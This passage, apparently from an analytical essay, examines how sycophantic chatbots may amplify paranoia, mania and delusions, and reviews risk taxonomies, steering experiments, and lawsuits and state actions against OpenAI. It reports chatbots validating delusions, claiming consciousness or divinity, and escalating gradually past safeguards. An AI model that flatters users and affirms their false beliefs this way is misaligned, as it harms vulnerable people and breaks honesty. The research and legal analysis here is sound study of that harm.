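A better training objective would probably prevent some of this harm, but some researchers, many of them psychiatrists, doubt that it would be enough. A training objective scores a model's replies, while in their view the harm comes from the pairing of a model with a particular person. A reassuring reply that most readers would quickly forget may persuade someone in the early stages of mania.

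*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated users, supports this view. The risk depended strongly on the combination of a user's psychiatric vulnerability and what that user wanted from the conversation. The same aim could be fairly harmless for one simulated user and harmful for another, so neither a list of bad requests nor a list of vulnerable people would be enough to predict the harm.

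A technology can also do damage while working as its makers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to make quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. Some historians think this helped bring about the war, though historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. Nobody sabotaged the railways, and they did not malfunction.

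OpenAI's focus on malicious users in April 2025 was not unusual. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven categories of harm drawn from the practices of leading AI companies and from draft regulations. They include biological weapons, cyberattacks, privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). The list does not include sycophancy, and its closest categories are misinformation and manipulation. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that a system can pass a growing list of checks for such harms and still be sycophantic.

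### Why the usual threat model does not fit

A man might tell a chatbot that his team didn't invite him to lunch and ask whether they are trying to exclude him. Over the next few weeks, he might come to believe that his colleagues are plotting against him, with the chatbot helping him work out how. The lunch example comes from an experiment in *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), but the later weeks are hypothetical. Unlike a hacker who wants help attacking a power station, this man isn't trying to harm anyone.

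Most defences against misuse rely on the user and the victim being different people, as a hacker and his victims are. Shah and colleagues propose training the model to refuse, reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted users, monitoring for threat actors, and restricting users who often set off the monitors. In the lunch case, the person asking is also the person harmed. Restricting his account might help him, but it would treat him as a suspect, and it is hard to see what vetting would mean when the risk factors are loneliness and lack of sleep. Suicide is a partial precedent, since developers already plan for users who may hurt themselves. But a mention of suicide is a warning sign that the system can recognise, unlike a mention of lunch.

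Red teaming also works less well when there is no attacker. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers try to misuse their own model, with extra advantages because a real attacker may try harder. The reasoning is roughly that if the developers can't cause harm with it, an outsider probably can't either. A skilled tester can play the part of a hacker, but it is much harder to play a man who is gradually losing trust in his colleagues, because the tester's own beliefs don't change and the tester can only judge the replies.

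A conversation can become harmful even if each reply looks fine. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) simulates such conversations over twelve turns. The user's early ideas can seem innocuous to both the user and the model. By turns seven to nine, the user relies on the model as a sole confidant, and by turns ten to twelve, the user proposes to act on the delusion. The study suggests that this gradual escalation may get past a model's safeguards. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that harm came most often from caring, curious replies that mirrored the user's feelings without qualification.

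Some simple arithmetic shows how harmless-looking replies can add up. Suppose the man starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a plot, which is odds of 1 to 4. He takes each agreeing reply as modest evidence, twice as likely if the plot is real as if it isn't. By Bayes's rule,

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ replies} = \text{odds before} \times k^n$$

where $k$ is how many times likelier he thinks such a reply is if the plot is real. With $k = 2$, one reply takes him from 20% to 33%, and four take him to 80%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, the correct value of $k$ is 1, and no number of replies should move him at all. His reasoning is sound except for the belief that the chatbot's agreement depends on the facts. A reviewer who read any one of the four replies would see only mild agreement.

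Finally, the man is unlikely to complain, because he likes the conversation. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* worries that people "confuse feeling good with therapeutic progress and support". There is usually nobody else to object either, because conversations with chatbots normally happen in private. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often flatter each other in meetings or at social gatherings, where others may ridicule it.

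### Two clinical accounts of the loop

Dohnány and colleagues call what happens between user and chatbot "bidirectional belief amplification". Their title refers to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. People tend to give more weight to information that fits what they already believe, to reason towards comforting conclusions, and to treat responsive machines as if they had minds. Chatbots tend to validate users, and they adapt to the conversation because the model generates each reply from the whole exchange so far.

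The loop follows from these tendencies. The man voices a suspicion and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. He becomes more certain, and his messages show it. The model bases its next reply on those messages and on its own earlier agreement, so that reply is likely to go further. As he grows more attached to the chatbot, he may also see less of the people who might have told him he was wrong. None of this requires further training of the model.

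Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, while another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation began with the missed lunch and ran for ten turns. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. In regression models, each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message, after allowing for that speaker's own earlier level. The coefficients were 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.

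This is fairly good evidence that the model picks up paranoia from its context. It is weak evidence about people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, because the "user" was the same model instructed to act paranoid. Some of the chatbots were also instructed to encourage paranoia, so the experiment shows what the loop could look like once an assistant does this, but not how often ordinary assistants do. Two of the psychiatrists on the paper report similar dynamics in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania, which makes the account more plausible but doesn't establish the cause.

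The other account, *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), appeared in June in a journal that Futurism identified as *Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience*. News reports called the pattern it describes the "amplification spiral", a phrase that comes from people who have been through one. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin divide the chatbot's side of the loop into three mechanisms that they think may work together.

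- **Linguistic alignment** means that the chatbot mirrors the user's words and sentence structure. In an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o that they cite, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved towards the model's language gradually.
- **Hyperpersonalised generation** means that the chatbot produces new material from the user's own history and ideas. One user asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages, and it reportedly found references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.
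- **Sycophancy**, in their narrower use of the word, is a stance of validating the user without challenge.

The receipt shows why they separate the last two. ChatGPT agreed with the man's suspicion that the receipt contained messages, and it also supplied the messages. Unlike a friend, a chatbot does not get tired or irritated and change the subject. Augustin and colleagues cite a press report of a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who talked to a chatbot for more than 300 hours.

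Their division helps in judging whether a better objective would be enough. If sycophancy causes nearly all the harm, a developer can prevent most of it by no longer rewarding approval. But researchers think models learn to mirror a user's style largely in pre-training, before anyone has rated a reply, and companies add personalisation on purpose. A less flattering assistant could still mirror its users and personalise its replies. However, Augustin and colleagues think sycophancy may matter most of the three, which is a reason to work on the objective first.

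They also criticise the comparison with *folie à deux*, because in the classic condition a dominant partner passes on an existing delusion, and a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. They still use the phrase as a metaphor for beliefs that drift when nobody challenges them. They distinguish cases where a chatbot worsens an existing illness from cases where a previously healthy person develops new delusions. For these new delusions, they think cults and conspiracy theories may be better comparisons than schizophrenia.

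Both accounts describe a process, but neither explains why it affects only a minority of users. Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical review from June 2026, adds that an existing vulnerability may lead to heavy chatbot use that then worsens the condition. Even so, a product that worsens an existing illness seems a proper subject for safety testing.

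### Where existing classifications place the harm

In 2019, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this focused attention on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or the system behaves in an unintended way. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology and incentives shape each other. They argued that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Similarly, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to find out what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

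The lunch case does not fit well under misuse, since the man wants no harm. It is partly an accident if the developer did not intend the chatbot to agree so readily, and partly structural if any company that made its chatbot challenge users more would lose them to a more agreeable competitor.

Google DeepMind's 2025 classification has four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Shah and colleagues say these may overlap and may not cover everything. They describe the key driver of misuse as "The user is an adversary" and that of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary". Mistakes occur when a system causes harm within a fairly short sequence of outputs, without knowing that it will. Structural risks are harms that no person or AI intends and that develop slowly enough that people could, in principle, counteract them.

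Under this scheme the harm ends up in several places:

| What happens | Where it fits | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot agrees with the user because raters rewarded agreement | Misalignment | Yes |
| The chatbot jokes about death, not knowing that the user is at a funeral | Mistake | No |
| An AI companion gradually draws the user away from friends | Structural risk | No |

The first row is surprising given the word "adversary", but Shah and colleagues explicitly list sycophancy as an example of misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should handle the severe ones, and structural risks because these often need political answers. Their plan also covers only harm serious enough to significantly damage humanity, and one man's delusion falls far below that threshold. These limits are reasonable for one paper, but they become a problem if a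 company treats the plan as a complete list of what to test for.

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, draw the line differently. They separate "emergent harms", which arise in natural conversation with a model that has had safety training, from harms that need an adversarial attack. To study them, they deliberately made three open models behave badly, using a method called activation steering. For each of up to eight harmful traits, such as validating emotions without offering guidance, they compared the model's internal activity when it showed the trait with its activity when it did not. The difference is a vector $v$, which they added while the model was writing:

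$$h_{\text{steered}} = h_{\text{original}} + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity at one layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Applying several pushes at once tends to make the model produce nonsense, so the researchers kept only the part of each vector that lay within the model's normal range of activity.

The steered models did much worse in conversations about mental health crises. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.1 to 3.0 in the more coherent of its two steered versions and to 2.3 in the other. Chia and colleagues also gave the models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard attack benchmark. No steered version gave unsafe answers to more than 1.35% of them, while the original Llama did so for 5.38%. A developer who looked only at the attack benchmark would have concluded that steering made Llama safer.

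The study's main contribution, a useful one, is to show that a model can pass a test for attacks and still be dangerous to a person in distress. It doesn't show that ordinary assistants have this problem. Chia and colleagues had to alter the models' internals to get the bad behaviour, and the unaltered models kept high scores through all 20 turns. Each "turn" was only one sentence of a longer message that somebody had written, so the test did not reproduce weeks of conversation. Other AI models did the scoring, and some altered models wrote less coherently, which may have lowered their scores.

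### Whether "misalignment" already covers it

One reply is that these harms don't need a new category, because misalignment in the broad sense already covers the April update. A long conversation is still an input, and a bad response to it is a fault in the model. Adding categories could also split a small field that already has the tools it needs.

This is mostly right as a definition, but it runs into two difficulties in practice. The first is that Shah and colleagues write that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment "(for specific inputs)", and someone has to choose those inputs. Testers will probably think to try the three-hundredth hour of a conversation about a plot at work only if they know how people use the product. The second is that the assessment depends on what the user has told the model. If a man has not mentioned that he stopped sleeping, a bad reply counts as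 a mistake, like the joke at the funeral. Once he has mentioned it, the same reply looks more like misalignment.

The other difficulty is that a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its designers intended. Suppose a company wants its companion app to be warm, remember everything and always be available, and succeeds. The app isn't misaligned, even in the broad sense, but it may harm a lonely user. The definition in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* refers to people's true welfare, so it would cover this case, but it is too broad to help anyone decide what to test.

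The choice of category affects who does the testing. Security specialists are good at thinking like attackers, and machine learning researchers are good at looking for faults inside a model, but neither group is especially likely to recognise early mania. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, began with listening sessions for more than 30 psychologists. Attorneys involved in court cases over young users' deaths helped write its criteria. Dohnány and colleagues also want teachers, therapists and users to be able to report problems after release, through a scheme like Britain's "yellow card" system for the side effects of medicines.

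Viewing harm as an interaction also means testing whole conversations, with a particular kind of user and particular settings. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, argue that memory, persona and manner change how reliable a chatbot seems, and so how far each statement shifts a user's beliefs. If they are right, a test with memory off may reveal little about the same model with memory on. Fixes also need to be tested together, because more empathy might reduce openly harmful replies while making users more dependent, according to the nine-chatbot audit. Even these tests would not measure harm itself. *EUDAIMONIA* looks for behaviour that tends to come before harm, and does not claim that a single bad reply injures anyone.

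Widening the scope of safety work has drawbacks. Detecting slow changes in belief requires examining private conversations over long periods, and somebody has to decide which changes are bad. Laukkonen and colleagues, who want AI systems to actively promote human flourishing, admit that this could become paternalism unless users choose the goals. A man who is wrong about his colleagues is also entitled to be wrong, up to a point, and no classification of risks can determine where that point is.

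The label may matter most for deciding who is to blame. Calling a harm "misuse" blames the user. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, compared two other labels in a LessWrong discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. When a product fails, he wrote, "accident" sounds to him like an accusation against its maker, as with Boeing and the 737 MAX, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

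But a structural explanation need not excuse anyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. That pressure helps explain their decision, but they still made it. Companies likewise decide how much a chatbot remembers, how warmly it talks and how readily it disagrees, whatever their competitors are doing.

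## The view that this is an unsafe product, and the reply that the harm is unproven

If a company chooses how warmly its chatbot talks and how readily it disagrees, those traits are features of a product it sells, and the law already has rules for products that hurt people. Lawyers for injured users and, more recently, American state governments have applied those rules to chatbots, which they can do without a theory of AI alignment.

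The opposing view is that nobody has proved a chatbot caused these illnesses and deaths, and that an agreeable assistant is harmless for most people and helps some. OpenAI makes parts of this argument in court.

### The commercial argument

On 6 November 2025, two American legal groups, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman in California state courts. Four concern people who died by suicide, one of them aged 17. In the other three, the plaintiffs say they suffered delusions and other serious mental harm. According to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), all seven people began by asking ChatGPT for help with everyday tasks such as schoolwork, recipes or writing.

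The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement, or how often and how long people use it. They cite its persistent memory, its human-like displays of empathy, and replies that only mirrored and affirmed the user's feelings. They also allege that the company compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch the model ahead of Google's Gemini in May 2024. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, said in a statement carried by Fortune that OpenAI had designed the model to "emotionally entangle users".

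Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, focuses more on the investors. According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits, and the company's valuation rose from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion after ChatGPT's launch. Florida alleges that OpenAI repeatedly overrode safety concerns in pursuit of capital and market share.

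The financial figures don't prove much, since nearly every fast-growing company has investors who want it to grow. The April 2025 launch is better evidence, because OpenAI gave more weight to user return rates than to its testers' doubts. However, the company's incentives differ somewhat from those of a social media site that sells its users' attention. A subscriber who talks to ChatGPT for 300 hours a month pays the same fee as one who talks for three, and costs far more to serve. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to want people to keep coming back, but a weaker one to want very long conversations.

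OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 but quickly brought GPT-4o back when users protested, Futurism recounts. A plaintiff can argue that this reversal put demand ahead of safety, while OpenAI can say it was respecting what its customers wanted. Most of the legal claims do not require a profit motive, though evidence of one may influence a jury and help a plaintiff who seeks punitive damages.

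### What each legal theory requires

The suits combine several legal theories, each of which depends on different facts. The details vary from state to state.

| Theory | The accusation | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design is unreasonably dangerous | A design feature that caused the injury and, in many states, a safer design that was feasible |
| Failure to warn | The company kept quiet about a risk | A risk the company knew or should have known about, and a warning that would have made a difference |
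| Deceptive practice | The company misled consumers | Misleading statements about the product, or important omissions |
| Public nuisance | The company endangered the health or safety of the public | Widespread harm, unreasonable conduct, and a link between them |

California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

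Chatbots don't fit this theory well. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that developers cannot say precisely why a generative AI system chooses certain words over others. If no engineer wrote the harmful sentence, it is harder to identify the defective part. But people at OpenAI decided to add memory, reward thumbs-up clicks and write "try to match the user's vibe" into the system prompt. Plaintiffs can challenge those decisions without explaining why the chatbot produced a particular sentence. They can also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, which suggests that a safer design was feasible by August 2025.

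Most of the suits also allege negligence, which concerns how carefully the company behaved, so the supposed week of testing matters more to that claim. Four of the families add that ChatGPT broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. It will probably be hard to show that any of this was deliberate if OpenAI was training the model to refer people to crisis services.

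The difficult part of a failure-to-warn claim is showing that a warning would have changed the outcome. Someone in a manic episode may well ignore a notice on the screen, but a relative might act on it, or a psychiatrist might start asking patients about their chatbots.

A deception claim avoids much of this difficulty, because a state seeking civil penalties does not usually have to prove that the product made anyone ill. The state compares what the company told the public with what it knew. It could therefore win such a case even if scientists never agreed on whether chatbots cause delusions.

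Public nuisance is the least predictable of the four legal theories. States used it against opioid manufacturers with mixed results, and in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the theory did not cover making and selling a lawful product.

A court may first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product at all, because product liability does not normally cover services. OpenAI's court filings call it a "software-based service". The leading decision so far came in May 2025, in a case that the mother of a teenager who died by suicide brought against Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit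 Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge treated the app as a product where the claims targeted its design, and was not prepared to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true. The case settled before the court reached the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, treats the product question as still open. It also cites a New York federal court's December 2025 dismissal of addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings. That court held that New York's product liability law requires physical injury, which would be a problem for a plaintiff there whose only injury was a delusion.

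Technology companies have also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people post. It seems a poor fit for chatbots, since the company's own model writes the replies. Social media companies have a stronger claim to its protection, but even they have started to lose in court. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

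Plaintiffs hope to separate design from content in the same way for chatbots. This is harder with sycophancy than with endless scrolling, which a site could remove without changing any posts, because a sycophantic design affects the words of the replies. The more a company has to accept those words as its own, the weaker its Section 230 defence becomes, and the more important the question of free speech.

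### The private cases

The seven suits followed one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) granted a petition, which OpenAI supported, to coordinate these eight cases and four others. Coordination puts related cases before one judge so that, for example, lawyers need to question each witness only once. The order does not address whether the claims are sound.

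One of the twelve plaintiffs is John Jacquez, a 34-year-old Californian with schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychotic symptoms with mood disturbances. He told Futurism that he had been stable from 2019 to 2024. In September 2024 he went into hospital after asking ChatGPT about a "mathematical cosmology" he thought he had discovered. His family had been doubtful, but ChatGPT had encouraged him. In April 2025 OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory, and within a day, according to transcripts in his lawsuit, it claimed to be a conscious being that his cosmology had brought to life. He went into hospital again. He later told ChatGPT about a vision he had while short of sleep in hospital, and it called the vision a revelation. He says he began to doubt his beliefs in August, when GPT-5 was released and responded to him differently.

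Jacquez got worse after one change to ChatGPT and better after another, which suggests that the product may have harmed him. Doctors look for a similar pattern when they suspect that a drug is causing a side effect. But psychotic episodes can also end without a change to the chatbot, and Jacquez was receiving treatment. His first crisis came seven months before the April update, so if ChatGPT did harm him, the harm did not begin with that update.

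Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI on 1 July 2026. He alleges that he repeatedly told ChatGPT he was taking medication for the condition, but it still agreed when he said he was Jesus Christ, and eventually claimed to be divine too. After several weeks he attempted suicide. The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions* reports that he wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to automatically end conversations about self-harm.

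Lines argues that OpenAI knew about his illness because he had told ChatGPT. Perhaps no employee ever read the messages, which makes "knew" a slightly odd word, but the information was available to the model when it replied, and OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress. If his account is accurate, the company would struggle to argue that ChatGPT had no way to tell him from any other user.

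In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the estate's suit because a separate suit over Adams's death was already under way in state court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue, reasoning that what caused her death and what caused his are not necessarily the same question, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

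As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT's design is defective or whether it caused anyone's illness or death. The rulings so far concern where the cases will be heard and whether they may go ahead.

### The states and the statutes

On 9 December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Replika, according to Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*, though the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) counts 40 states. The attorneys general linked chatbots to at least six deaths. They also described sycophantic outputs as the result of a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval, and called them "dark patterns". This is close to the specification-failure view, put in terms of consumer law, although companies do not train commercial assistants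 on approval alone. The attorneys general reminded the companies that state laws already require them to warn users of risks and to avoid marketing defective products.

Florida became the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. Its case came after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. It therefore includes alleged misuse as well as harm to users who intended no harm. When the state opened a criminal investigation in April, OpenAI said ChatGPT was "a general-purpose tool" and not responsible for the crime, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

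In September Florida asked for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the state wants to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, from describing it as safer or more human than it is, and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. It also wants a ban on developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval.

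Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. Arizona's attorney general alleges "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails", in a press release quoted by RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. According to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

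The states' lawsuits therefore combine two kinds of danger. One is a chatbot that agrees with a vulnerable teenager. The other is the "cyberhacking agents" described in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), AI systems that broke into other companies' computers. The allegation that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests its systems applies to both, but otherwise they have less in common. A jury could learn almost nothing about what ChatGPT did to a user in 2025 from an agent that hacked a company in July 2026, and a limit on self-improving models would not make today's chatbot any less agreeable. A judge who granted that limit would also have to decide what "aligned with human values" means, which AI researchers have not agreed on.

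OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It added that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or similar purposes, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Those figures describe the typical teenager, but they can't rule out harm to the few who use it for hours. The states' allegations may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of the teenage version's protections do not work as intended.

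Legislators have moved faster than the courts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", roughly AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and must publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. The chatbot must by default remind users the operator knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York requires similar reminders for all users of AI companions, and Utah regulates chatbots that offer mental health support.

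These laws barely address sycophancy. A chatbot could display every required notice on time and still tell a man that his colleagues are plotting against him. An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted features that reward users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

### The case that the harm is unproven

A sceptic can begin with the size of the user base. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put it at more than 900 million people a week. Population studies suggest that, very roughly, 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode in a given year. If ChatGPT had no effect at all, and its users were like everyone else, then

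$$900{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{25}{100{,}000} = 225{,}000$$

of them would still have a first episode each year. Many would presumably talk to ChatGPT while it was happening, and some of the transcripts would be horrifying. A few dozen lawsuits cannot show that the number has gone up, particularly as lawyers and journalists look for the worst cases and people who came to no harm have nothing to sue over.

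This calculation is a problem for both sides, though. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 5%, there would be about 11,000 extra cases a year, and nobody could tell from the court filings, so the small number of suits is not evidence of safety either.

Many of the people in these cases were also ill or struggling beforehand. Jacquez and Lines had serious diagnoses, and Soelberg had a history of alcohol abuse. Mania makes people talkative and sleepless, so an episode that was starting anyway might lead to long conversations with a chatbot, which would then look like the cause. Allan Brooks, one of the seven November plaintiffs, is a partial exception, since he says he had no previous mental illness.

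An earlier illness does not defeat a legal claim, because courts generally hold a company liable for injuring someone even if that person was unusually fragile. But the plaintiff must show that the product left the person worse off than they would otherwise have been, and no one can observe how Lines's year would have gone without ChatGPT.

OpenAI has made the causal argument most fully in the Raine case. Its lawyers told the court that the boy's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He had also told ChatGPT that people around him ignored his calls for help. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family's complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. Claims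 Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The hundred referrals may help the plaintiffs' case as much as OpenAI's. They suggest that ChatGPT did not simply encourage him, but also that it repeatedly detected the danger and the conversations continued. The November plaintiffs allege that OpenAI could have interrupted such conversations or flagged them for human review, and chose not to.

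Some people also say that chatbots have helped them. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people whom the app had harmed may have stopped using it, so it has much the same weaknesses as the lawsuits. But these reports should count as some evidence if anecdotes of harm do.

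Trials of chatbots built for therapy provide stronger evidence. In a 2017 trial, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile assigned 70 students either to Woebot, a mostly scripted chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, or to an e-book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, which writes its own replies as ChatGPT does, in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Eight weeks after the trial began, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% in Therabot users with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31% in those with anxiety. People on a waiting list improved much less.

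These trials show that talking to a sympathetic machine is not harmful in itself, and can be good for people. They show much less about ChatGPT. Heinz and colleagues trained Therabot on conversations their team wrote around established therapies, and staff monitored what it told the participants. Neither trial was designed to treat mania or psychosis. Some of the benefit may also have come from receiving any attention at all, which comparison with a waiting list does not control for. A lawyer for the plaintiffs might even cite Therabot as a safer design that OpenAI could have built. In litigation over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI told a federal court in November that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

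The sceptics' last argument is that adults should be free to choose agreeable assistants, just as they are free to drink, gamble and choose friends who flatter them. In experiments, people often prefer such assistants. Some of the proposed remedies would also hurt people. If ChatGPT ended every conversation that mentioned self-harm, as Lines asks, it would cut some people off just when they had finally talked about it.

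This argument is persuasive for adults who know what they are choosing. A user who asks for a cheerful companion and gets one has little to complain about. But the man who thinks his colleagues are plotting against him hasn't chosen flattery, because he takes the chatbot's agreement for an honest opinion. The argument is weaker still for a 16-year-old, and it doesn't apply to Suzanne Adams, who was harmed by someone else's conversations with a chatbot.

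### What each side would have to show

To convince a careful sceptic, the plaintiffs' side would need to show that people who used a more agreeable assistant did worse than similar people who used a less agreeable one. More individual stories, however terrible, are unlikely to be enough. OpenAI may already have some of the data from its April 2025 A/B test. If the company randomly chose which users received the new model, it could compare later signs of crisis in the two groups, and the result would not be skewed by who had decided to sue.

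Such a comparison might still miss a real effect. If five million people used the new model for a week, about 24 would have a first psychotic episode anyway, so only a very large increase would stand out. More common warning signs, such as messages about not sleeping or about a special mission, would be a better measure. Plaintiffs might obtain such data through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence.

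To persuade those who consider this an unsafe product, sceptics would need a similar comparison that found no difference. It would have to follow people with a history of mania or psychosis for months. Good results for the average user would not be enough, just as a medicine that helps most patients can still need a warning for the few it harms. The argument from adult choice would require sceptics to show that users understand how readily their assistant agrees with them, and want it anyway.

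## Whether training on approval produces agreement and manipulation

The lawsuits, and much of the theory before them, depend on the claim that training on approval makes an assistant agreeable. Researchers can test this without settling whether anyone was harmed, by measuring how agreeable a model is before and after training it on approval.

Early studies did not establish why language models agree with their users. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that the models tend to repeat a user's stated opinions back to them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Perez and colleagues saw the same agreement in large models that had only been pre-trained, and that RLHF neither added to it nor removed it, although people often blame RLHF. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and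 then examined human comparisons of the kind that developers train on. After allowing for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. This preference was a plausible cause of sycophancy, but they had not shown that training on it made the assistants sycophantic.

### How a taste for agreement passes from raters to models

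Shapira and colleagues work out the step in between. If RLHF with its penalty for drift worked perfectly, the probability of each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ would become

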